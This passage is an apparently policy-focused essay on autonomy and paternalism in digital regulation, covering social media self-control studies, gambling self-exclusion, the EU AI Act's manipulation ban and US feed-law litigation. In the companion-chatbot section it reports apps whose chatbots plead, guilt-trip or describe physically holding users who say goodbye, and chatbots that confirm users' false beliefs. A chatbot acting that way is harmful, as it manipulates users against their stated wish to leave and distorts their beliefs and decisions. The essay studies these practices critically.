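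The legal basis also affects what the Commission has to prove. The Commission relies on risks to physical and mental wellbeing, which for adults must be serious, and not on Article 25's rule against interfering with free and informed decisions. "Autopilot" and "self-control" are terms about autonomy, but in these cases they only help support a finding about health. If Leila loses three hours a night but stays well, her frustration alone does little to support the Commission's case.

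### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists have tried to measure how common Leila's problem is. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who owned Android phones. An app recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up about two and a half hours a day.

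The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. People's phone use today is therefore partly a result of their use last month.

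The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so users could not raise it immediately, though some versions of the tool let them postpone a limit after a wait. The researchers didn't pay participants to use the tool, but their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would gain little from such a tool because she could just put the phone down, so people who set binding limits seem to expect that they won't stop on their own.

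The headline estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, comes from a model and not directly from either experiment. In the model, use depends on enjoyment, habit and temptation, an extra pull at the moment of use that the person would earlier have preferred to resist. The researchers inferred the strength of temptation from how people used the limits, how much they valued being paid to use their phones less, and how far they underestimated their future use. They then calculated how much people would use the apps without temptation.

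The estimate is useful because it does not rely on asking people whether they feel addicted. But the calculation treats what people want beforehand as the standard and any departure from it as an error. Rizzo and Whitman objected to the same assumption in research on saving. The sample is also a limitation, because the researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts for a study of phone use, and ran it in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home.

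The 31% figure is also an average, which implies that people would still choose more than two-thirds of their use in advance and that some have no problem at all.

Later work suggests that fewer people are addicted to social media than think they are. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a second study, leading people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. These findings are consistent with the 31%, because someone can scroll for longer than she meant to without being clinically addicted. They also suggest that people pick up the word "addiction" from news reports and judge themselves by it.

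The benefits of stopping also look modest on average. In a 2025 study of the weeks before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who left for only one. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.04. Gains in happiness alone would therefore be a weak reason to restrict feeds, at least for the average adult.

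People also don't always keep the limits they want. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, with calls and texts still available. On average their attention and wellbeing improved, but only about a quarter of them kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Leila can imagine a tool that would solve her problem, but no such tool would help the people studied in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper by Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth. The researchers asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a deactivation that would include other students at their university, and whether the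 students would pay for it to happen or want to be paid to accept it. Real money depended on the answers, which gave the students a reason to take the questions seriously.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would have to receive this much to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Users would pay this much for everyone, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Non-users would pay this much for others to leave | $67 | $39 |
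| Share of users worse off because the platform exists | 64% | 48% |

The second row suggests that much of the high value students place on both platforms in the first row comes from not wanting to be the only one missing. Each platform makes life worse for people who aren't on it, so students join and stay even though many would rather it did not exist. The researchers call this a product market trap.

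The last row is inferred from the payments; students did not vote on abolishing TikTok. They might feel differently about losing an app for good than about going four weeks without it. They may also have found it hard to picture a campus without Instagram, or may have liked the idea of improving their classmates. College students are probably more trapped than their parents, because their social lives depend unusually heavily on what everyone else is doing. Even so, the gap between the first two rows is too large for these caveats to explain easily.

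The small gains in the later deactivation experiment do not refute the trap. Participants left while nearly all their friends stayed, and Bursztyn and colleagues think people lose out by leaving in that situation. A proper test would have to remove a platform from a whole group of friends for months.

### Gamblers who ask to be turned away

Gambling law has long let people restrict themselves. GAMSTOP, the British register for online gambling, opened in 2018, and since March 2020 every online gambling company licensed in Great Britain has had to take part. A gambler enters her personal details and chooses to be excluded for six months, one year or five years. The companies must check their customers against the register and refuse her. She cannot shorten the period. The exclusion continues after the period ends until she asks GAMSTOP to lift it and waits another 24 hours.

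More than half a million people had registered by 2025. Sweden's register, Spelpaus, opened in 2019 and also covers casinos and other high-street gambling that requires customers to identify themselves. More than 100,000 of Sweden's about ten million people have used it to exclude themselves.

It is harder to establish whether exclusion works. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) followed 161 people for up to two years after they excluded themselves from casinos in Quebec, and found that their urge to gamble fell and their sense of control rose. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to sign up when their gambling problems are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. A randomized trial would be hard to justify because researchers would have to refuse exclusion to some of the people who ask for it.

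The ways people get around self-exclusion are better documented. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff surveyed about a thousand Swedish online gamblers. Of the small group who had excluded themselves through Spelpaus, the national register, 38% said they had gambled anyway, often at online casinos. A national register binds only companies with a national licence, and a desperate gambler can find others. The register still makes gambling much less convenient for many people, which may be enough to stop them most of the time.

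Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, restricts every customer. In 2016 it set a ceiling of 20,000 kroner (roughly $2,000) on what a customer could lose in a month across its games. Customers also have to choose their own limit at or below the ceiling. Someone who can comfortably afford to lose 30,000 kroner in a month cannot do so with Norsk Tipping, however carefully she has thought about it.

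Surveys by the University of Bergen found that 1.4% of the Norwegian population were problem gamblers in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. The fall is encouraging, but the ceiling shouldn't be credited with all of it, because the fall came years after the ceiling, and the pandemic and tighter rules on advertising by foreign companies came in between.

The argument for a universal ceiling is that self-exclusion helps only those who admit they have a problem. Many gamblers sign up only after they have lost a great deal, and others never do. A ceiling protects them before that point. It also lets people go on gambling moderately, whereas a self-exclusion register bars them entirely. But a ceiling applies without the consent that makes self-exclusion so easy to defend. The half of the Norwegian system that requires customers to set their own limit comes closer to consent, because they choose the amount.

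Leila has nothing like GAMSTOP, which doesn't let gamblers back in whenever they ask. She can set a daily limit in her app, but she can also dismiss it when it appears.

### Binding oneself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. A Ulysses contract, in which someone tells others to ignore what he later says, is named after this story.

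The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave self-binding its standard analysis in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves when they make one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The method has to work through something outside their own heads, such as a rope. Leila would bind herself by handing her phone to her sister, but not by resolving each night to stop at eleven.

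The American economist Thomas Schelling thought that people who restrict themselves in this way behave as if two selves took turns being in charge. One of his examples, in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), is a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in disgust and is out three hours later looking for an open shop. In a 1984 article, Schelling described a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could leave a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would send if a random test showed that they had used cocaine. A doctor, for instance, might address the letter to the board that licensed him.

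Schelling also noticed that the law gives people little help with such schemes. If Leila promises her sister £100 for every night she scrolls past eleven, a court is unlikely to enforce it. If she promises only herself, she can release herself at any time. Self-exclusion registers are unusual because the state requires a third party to hold people to their promise.

It is not obvious why a person's earlier decision to be restricted should override their later wish not to be. Coming first gives the decision no special authority, since people are allowed to change their minds. Having made it calmly is not enough either. Schelling considered a woman who asks her doctor, before she goes into labour, to refuse her an anaesthetic even if she begs for it. She is calm when she asks, but she may be bad at imagining the pain, which she will know first-hand once she is in labour.

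Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates, and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will grow conservative, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Ulysses wanted to be released only while he could hear the Sirens, but the nobleman's new values are as stable as his old ones. Many readers feel that his wife should keep her promise, but probably for the peasants' sake or because she gave her word. It is much less clear that she would be respecting his autonomy by keeping it.

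The best reason to keep Ulysses tied to the mast is that his change of mind is temporary and has a cause he foresaw. He wants the same thing before and after the song, and at almost any other time he would reject the influence that makes him beg for release. This is close to Christman's test of alienation. The crew can follow Ulysses's own judgement without deciding for themselves whether the Sirens are worth dying for.

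Some psychiatric patients want to be restricted in this way. A person with bipolar disorder may sign a directive asking for treatment during a future manic episode, even if she refuses it then, and Dutch law provides for such documents. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the UK with the condition, and 82% of the 565 who answered the question endorsed the idea. Many said they knew from earlier episodes that illness distorts their thinking. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, but they had experienced both states of mind, which Schelling's expectant mother might not have.

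Leila at one in the morning is not manic, and she could pass any test of legal capacity. But she resembles Ulysses because the next day she again wants what she wanted at ten o'clock. That seems enough to justify holding her to a lock for the rest of the night, though it would not justify a five-year lock. If she still wants to scroll after thinking about it for a week, she looks more like the nobleman than Ulysses, and a good system would let her out. GAMSTOP's five-year option is easier to defend because someone who relapses can lose her house.

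### From wanting limits to imposing them

Ulysses asked to be tied up, but he also stopped his crew's ears with wax, which they had not asked for. A legislator who turns the wishes of people like Leila into a rule for everyone treats other users like the crew. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier comparison between constitutions and self-binding, because people who write constitutions often want to bind others. A majority of users who vote for limits on a feed may want to do the same.

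Their stated wishes may also be a poor guide. People who read every week that phones are bad for them will tend to say they want to use them less. Anderson and Wood's gap between 18% and 2% fits this explanation. Limits that people set for themselves are better evidence than survey answers, because keeping to them means giving something up. The effect in *Digital Addiction* lasted twelve weeks, which is hard to explain by participants wanting to please the researchers, though they may have set a few limits for that reason.

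Even reliable evidence of Leila's wish is no evidence about Owen. How much this matters depends on the rule.

| Rule | Leila, who wants to stop at eleven | Owen, who is content |
|---|---|---|
| The app must offer a lock that users cannot lift until morning | Gets what she wants, if she sets it | Unaffected |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll start switched off | Gets some help until she switches them on | Switches them on once |
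| Everyone must take a long break after an hour | Gets help she may welcome | Has to wait every night |
| Nobody may watch for more than two hours a day | Gets a limit she did not choose | Cannot spend his evenings as he wishes |

The first rule follows from what people like Leila want. It enforces her own decision, and Owen has no grounds to complain. The second needs a further argument, but not a strong one, because there has to be some default and Owen can change it in a moment. The last two override Owen's wishes, and Leila can't consent on his behalf.

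The European Commission's demands fall across the second and third rows. It asks Meta to switch features off by default, which leaves users free to turn them back on. Its call for "effective" breaks is harder to assess. The Commission objects that TikTok's current tools "introduce limited friction", but friction was what made Amazon's cancellation process objectionable. Friction is acceptable when it holds Leila to a limit she has set, but a user who has thought about it and wants to continue has a complaint much like Carla's if friction holds him up. It is unclear from the press releases whether users would choose these breaks or platforms would impose them.

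A supporter of stricter rules can reply that locks mostly help organised people. Only a quarter of the participants in Castelo's study kept theirs on, and the users with the worst problem may be the last to look for a setting. That is a good argument for making the choice hard to miss, perhaps by asking every new user when she would like the app to stop. Dittmer wants platforms to go further by turning off infinite scroll and autoplay by default and offering tools that carry out users' wishes. Owen could still turn both features back on.

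Arguing that everyone needs protection is riskier. The findings against TikTok refer to "vulnerable adults" as well as minors, and an earlier post on Verfassungsblog (2026) connects this with the view that vulnerability online may be universal. That view is partly right, since nobody is immune to a well-designed feed. But if universal vulnerability made all online choices insufficiently voluntary, a soft paternalist could overrule any of them, and Owen could not show that he is an exception. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would restrict addictive features and loot boxes, raises the same problem.

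The collective trap provides a different reason to regulate. A student in the trap may have good self-control. She spends only the ten minutes a day she planned on Instagram, which she uses because her friends arrange everything there, but she would rather none of them used it. The Ulysses argument doesn't apply because her earlier self doesn't need protection from her later one, and a lock would only cut her off from her friends.

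Mill described a problem with the same structure in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined factory workers who would all be better off with a nine-hour day for the same pay, but only if nobody worked ten. Each worker gains by working longer while the others stop at nine, so an agreement could collapse without a law to enforce it. Mill thought such a law would "give effect to" the workers' judgement of their own interest rather than overrule it. This is a respectable liberal reason for a restriction, and it does not depend on anyone being weak or confused.

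Unlike self-exclusion, a collective rule would restrict people who have not consented and whose decisions are not flawed. On Bursztyn and colleagues' figures, about a third of TikTok users and half of Instagram users are not worse off because the platform exists, and many of them would lose something so that other users could benefit. The argument for such a rule also applies to fashionable clothes and expensive weddings, which can trap people in the same way.

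It also does not fit the remedies the Commission has proposed. The students complain that everyone else is on the platform, and switching off autoplay does not change that. It might get Leila to bed by midnight, but a student who uses Instagram for fear of missing parties would still need an account.

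## Companion chatbots and the EU ban on manipulative AI

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Many users end a chat by saying goodbye, as they would with a person, so the company knows exactly when they have decided to leave. On some companion apps, the chatbot then asks them to stay, which doesn't happen when someone closes a video app.

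### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, which has been online since 2008, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer chatbots. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app and sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish,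 which promotes wellbeing and is run as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. About one in eight of the manipulative replies described holding the user back, as if by force.

The users in this test were simulated, but the replies came from the real apps. Someone who has used an app for a year might get different replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Users write many of the characters on such apps, so some of the clingy replies may come from characters that somebody wrote to be clingy.

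To test how the replies affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

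| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
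| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did, but not because people enjoyed the conversation more. The hint made people curious. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each manipulative message, often to tell Jessie off. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and in three-quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite to the chatbot. One person offered to come back after eight in the evening, even though Jessie had just described grabbing them by the arm.

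The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times from such replies, sounds more dramatic than a minute and a half. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so their goodbyes are weaker evidence of a wish to leave than a real user's. Guilt had no detectable effect on how long people stayed, but it might after a year with a companion, because 15 minutes is too short to become attached to one.

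The hint is the most worrying of the five tactics. It kept people chatting longest, and readers were no more likely to say they would quit the app after seeing it than after a neutral reply, although they rated it as more manipulative. A company therefore has little commercial reason to avoid it, as with the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested.

### The ban, condition by condition

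Suppose that Ravi, who is 34 and lives alone, has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for a year. One night he types that he is going to bed, and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" He stays for a few more minutes. The next night it replies with the hint instead, and he stays longer.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative and exploitative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets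 the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Because the fines are the highest in the act, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, applies only if an AI system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
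3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The plea probably meets the first condition. It is made openly, so it fits poorly with Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but the act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The company also need not have planned the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback. This matters because De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for the replies they found. A company can answer that the behaviour was "merely incidental" and that it had taken precautions,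 but that would be hard to believe of an app that responds manipulatively to more than half of all goodbyes when another popular app never does.

The experiments are good evidence on the second and fourth conditions because people received replies at random, so the difference in how long they stayed must come from the replies. The authority can normally consider how an average member of the group the system targets would react, so it would not have to prove what Ravi himself would have done, though it may look at a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. The difficulty is that "materially" requires a substantial effect, and the hint added 82 seconds on average.

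The third condition is harder to meet. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires people to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system may affect their behaviour. Ravi knows that he can close the app and that he has work in the morning. He may not know that such replies keep people chatting, so the authority could argue that the condition is met. Its case is slightly stronger for the hint than for the plea, because Ravi can't judge whether the "one more thing" is worth staying up for until he has stayed up for it. But like Carla with her Prime subscription, Ravi has already made an informed decision. The reply makes that decision awkward to carry out, a problem that a condition about information doesn't describe well.

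Most cases would fail the fifth condition. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing a minute and a half of sleep is not a serious harm of any of these kinds. Repetition makes the case slightly stronger. If the hint kept Ravi up 82 seconds longer every night, he would lose about eight hours of sleep a year, but he would probably stop falling for it long before the year was over.

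An authority would do better to treat the goodbye as one part of a larger pattern. The guidelines include the example of a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. If Ravi had stopped seeing his friends and become seriously ill, internal records showing that the company had tested pleas to keep lonely users online would be powerful evidence. The authority would still need to show a plausible causal link between the technique, his behaviour and his illness. The company could reply that he was lonely before he downloaded the app. The guidelines do excuse companies from harm caused by outside factors they could not reasonably foresee, but this defence is less persuasive from a company that sells its product to lonely people.

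### Children, older people and the lonely

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, this is because these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions.

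If Ravi were 14, the case against the app would be considerably stronger. The guidelines describe a system that, by imitating human emotions, encourages unhealthy attachment in children, prolongs their use and distorts their understanding of real relationships. Under the guidelines, a harm may also be significant for a child when it would not be for an adult. An authority would still need evidence of serious harm, and De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults.

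Ravi is 34, so his age does not bring him under this provision, and loneliness would not either. The European Commission explains that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can experience it, although a company that exploits it may still break the general ban on manipulation. Excluding loneliness is strange in the case of companion apps, since it is an obvious reason to use one.

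Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that any list of vulnerable groups will have this problem. There is always another group to add, and people become vulnerable and recover without changing groups. Someone may be easy to influence through attachment but hard to fool about facts. They also object that official labels can stigmatise people and give others an excuse to overrule them. They would instead look at the situation, including what the person is going through, what the conversation is about, how the relationship with the system is developing and whether the company profits from longer use. They would keep group membership as one of several reasons for extra care, mainly because of children, whose risk may not show in what they type.

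This describes Ravi much better than the act's list does. But to respond to his situation, the app has to monitor his mood and his attachment to it, which is the same information someone would need to exploit him. Facebook's alleged interest in teenagers who felt worthless shows why people might not want a company to have that information. Xu and colleagues want systems to adjust their replies without diagnosing users or classifying them permanently, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Their approach would work better as a design standard. It is too flexible for a ban backed by fines of 7% of turnover, because a company needs to know in advance what it may not do.

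Article 5(1)(b) could also lead to paternalism, because it doesn't require authorities to examine how a person makes decisions. Suppose a lucid woman of 80 enjoys her companion chatbot and knows why it asks her to stay. The ban shouldn't apply in her case, because her age would have to make her vulnerable, and it may not. But without that requirement, an authority could easily treat her age as proof that she is vulnerable.

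### Why impaired autonomy is not enough

The European Commission says that both bans are meant to protect people's autonomy and wellbeing, and it objects to AI that reduces people to "mere tools". But damage to autonomy is not enough on its own for the ban on manipulation to apply. A system could meet the first four conditions by using a manipulative technique that seriously impairs people's ability to decide and changes what they do, and Article 5 would still permit it if nobody was likely to suffer significant harm.

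Mill's bridge example is a good argument for this choice. The official may seize the man because the man doesn't know about the danger and the danger is serious. Nobody would think it right to seize him to keep him from stepping in a puddle he hadn't noticed. The ban on manipulation also requires both an impaired decision and serious harm, so it is quite different from hard paternalism. Officials can't use it against a product merely because they think the product is bad for people.

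The harm condition also makes the ban depend less on contested ideas about autonomy. Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere plea counts as manipulation, but they would more easily agree that a suicide is a harm. Such pleas are also very common between people. Friends say "Oh, don't go yet" at the end of a dinner, and a chatbot trained on human conversation will sometimes produce the same words. If the ban had the same fines but no harm condition, companies might make their chatbots as cold as possible. Xu and colleagues point out that coldness can hurt people too, especially those who are distressed because nobody believes them.

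On the other hand, people can have a serious complaint without suffering serious harm, as victims of trespass often do. The act's ban does not cover a fitness app that secretly manipulates a user into exercising more, although Susser and colleagues would say that the manipulation damages his autonomy even as it improves his health.

The condition also excludes small losses spread across many people. The European Commission considers how many people are affected, but it requires the effect on each of them to be significant. The American unfairness test lets a lawyer add such losses together. A loss of 82 seconds for each of three million users adds up to more than 68,000 hours, but it would not count under Article 5.

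A third objection is that the harm may be hard to detect in time. The European Commission notes that psychological harm can build up slowly and may not be apparent at first. Authorities are allowed to act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely, but the best evidence of that risk is often in the company's own records. The experiment with the hint also suggests that the subtlest tactics produce few complaints.

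The threshold seems right for a ban with penalties this severe, provided that other laws deal with the cases below it. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices apply to chatbots and do not require significant harm, though an authority would have to show that staying in a chat is the kind of commercial decision those rules cover. A narrower rule could require companion apps to let users say goodbye without trying to keep them chatting. Complying would cost an honest company almost nothing, and enforcement would not require proof that Ravi was ill.

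### When people approve and when they regret it

Ravi at least tried to leave. In many conversations with chatbots, the user asks for the influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a general-purpose chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

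- **Reality distortion:** the user may come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on him.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her boyfriend is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

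Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though that is a loose measure of agreement on a scale with only four levels.

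These figures describe a potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or what she does next. The study also does not treat all dependence as disempowering. For example, a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still goes where she wants.

Anthropic stresses that the users were "not being passively manipulated". They asked what to do and usually accepted the answer. Although these conversations may reduce users' autonomy, Article 5(1)(a) would be hard to apply to most of them because it requires a manipulative or deceptive technique, and writing a message that someone asked for is not obviously either.

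The most useful results for a theory of autonomy come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell well below average when the conversation showed that a user had actually acted against her values or adopted a value judgment that was not her own, but it stayed above average when she had adopted a false belief.

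The study compared different conversations rather than following people over time, so it does not show that people approve at first and change their minds once they have acted. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because one of the signs the researchers used to identify such cases was that the user expressed regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will rate it badly. Those who regretted a message but never went back to tell Claude are missing from the count. The ratings do show that approval at the time is poor evidence that a conversation served the user well.

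Still, in the study's summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, people who regretted sending partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude say things like "it wasn't me". Their regret is very close to what Christman means by alienation. So should the law, or a developer, go by what people think afterwards?

Suppose Hannah asks Claude to write to her ex-boyfriend and sends the result unchanged. He blocks her, and she decides the message was not really her. If he had written back warmly, she might have remembered the same message as finally finding the right words. Her later judgement depends partly on how he reacted, which has little to do with whether she acted autonomously when she sent it. Regret is therefore evidence that something went wrong, but it can't be the test of whether someone acted autonomously.

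Waiting for regret does not work for people who acquire false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues describe users who came to believe in conspiracies against them and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them went on believing. Like Beth after the brainwashing, they approve of the result because of what the influence did to them. The conversations that did the most damage may therefore never lose their good ratings.

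A better moment is when the person knows how the influence worked and is no longer under it. For Hannah, that might be the next morning, when she can reread the draft before sending anything and ask whether she would say this to his face. For Ravi, the best evidence came before the influence began, when he typed that he was going to bed. Neither has to wait to see how things turn out. The conspiracy believer may never reach such a moment without help from other people, and for him it matters more whether his beliefs are true.

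### Endorsement as a rule for chatbots

AI developers already use a standard of this kind. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should not simply do the work for her. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more weight on a particular good, users' connections with other people. Its October 2025 version tells models to support those connections even when a user treats the chatbot as a companion.

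Anthropic's standard leaves more of the decision to the user. If a hermit has thought about his life and prefers a chatbot to his neighbours, his reliance on it could meet the standard, whereas OpenAI's rule would have the chatbot keep encouraging him to see people. But Anthropic's standard is hard to apply because the chatbot usually has to guess, often from a single conversation, what Hannah would think if she considered the matter properly. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment because transcripts rarely show people's real values, and the chatbot has the same problem when it replies.

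Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots might check in with users from time to time, as friends do. This would help people who have never thought about how much they rely on a chatbot, but it would help less with those who already treat the chatbot as an authority, because the check-in would come from a source they no longer question. A check-in from a company that earns money from longer chats would also deserve some suspicion.

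Training may not solve the problem either. Developers commonly train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 invented conversations that invited disempowering answers. Choosing its highest-scoring replies did not much change how often such answers appeared. If developers want chatbots to meet a standard of reflection, they will probably have to train for it directly, using evidence of what people think later as well as what they like at the time.

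The standard is much easier to apply when people have already said what they want. A goodbye is a clear statement, and a chatbot can accept it without a theory of Ravi's deeper values. Ravi could also deliberately choose a companion that begs him to stay, since some people enjoy a jealous or possessive character in a story. The European Commission allows for choices like this. In its example, a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and the user freely agrees. The begging would then be part of what Ravi asked for, provided that the app told him what he was choosing and let him switch it off. He has made no such choice if the app begs by default.

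## US court challenges to feed laws: autonomy as an argument against regulation

A law regulating how companion apps respond when users say goodbye would restrict the words a company sends its customers. In the United States, the company would challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. One of the main philosophical arguments for that freedom, also based on autonomy, is that people who govern their own lives must be free to judge for themselves what they hear, so a government may not shield them from it. A long dispute over social media feeds in California shows how far this argument protects the design of an app.

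### What California's law requires

Judge Ryan Nelson wrote in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) that California thinks personalised feeds "work too well". In 2024 the state passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The law defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform may not provide such a feed to someone it knows is under 18 unless a parent consents.

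Suppose Mia, the fifteen-year-old who deleted her selfie, lives in California. Unless her parents consent, her video app can't choose the next video based on whether she watched the last one to the end. It can still show her videos she searches for, videos from accounts she follows, and whatever is popular with everyone.

The law has several other parts, and the courts have treated them differently.

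| Requirement for users under 18 | What the courts have done |
|---|---|
| A parent must consent to a personalised feed | Refused to block it; the companies have appealed |
| Such a feed is limited to an hour a day unless a parent changes this | Refused to block it; the companies have appealed |
| Only connected users can see a minor's posts, unless a parent changes this | Refused to block it |
| The app hides how many likes a post has, unless a parent changes this | Blocked it |
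| Limits on notifications at certain hours | Blocked them |
| Companies must report each year how many minors use their services | Blocked it |
| Companies must check users' ages from January 2027 | Found the challenge premature |

### Whether a feed is speech

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to stop SB 976, arguing that it restricts the speech of platforms, minors and adults. In its view, platforms speak to minors through what they recommend, minors would lose access to posts and to a public audience for their own, and adults would first have to prove that they are adults.

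In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, left most of the law standing. Writing for the court, Nelson said that an algorithm is more likely to count as speech the more it carries out human editorial decisions, and that one that only gives users what they appear to want probably doesn't count. He did not decide whether feeds in general are speech, because a court has to examine how each platform's feed works. For the same reason, NetChoice could not argue the point on its members' behalf. Its challenge to the whole law also failed, because it had not shown how the law would apply across the internet, where it might cover chess.com or Airbnb as well as Instagram.

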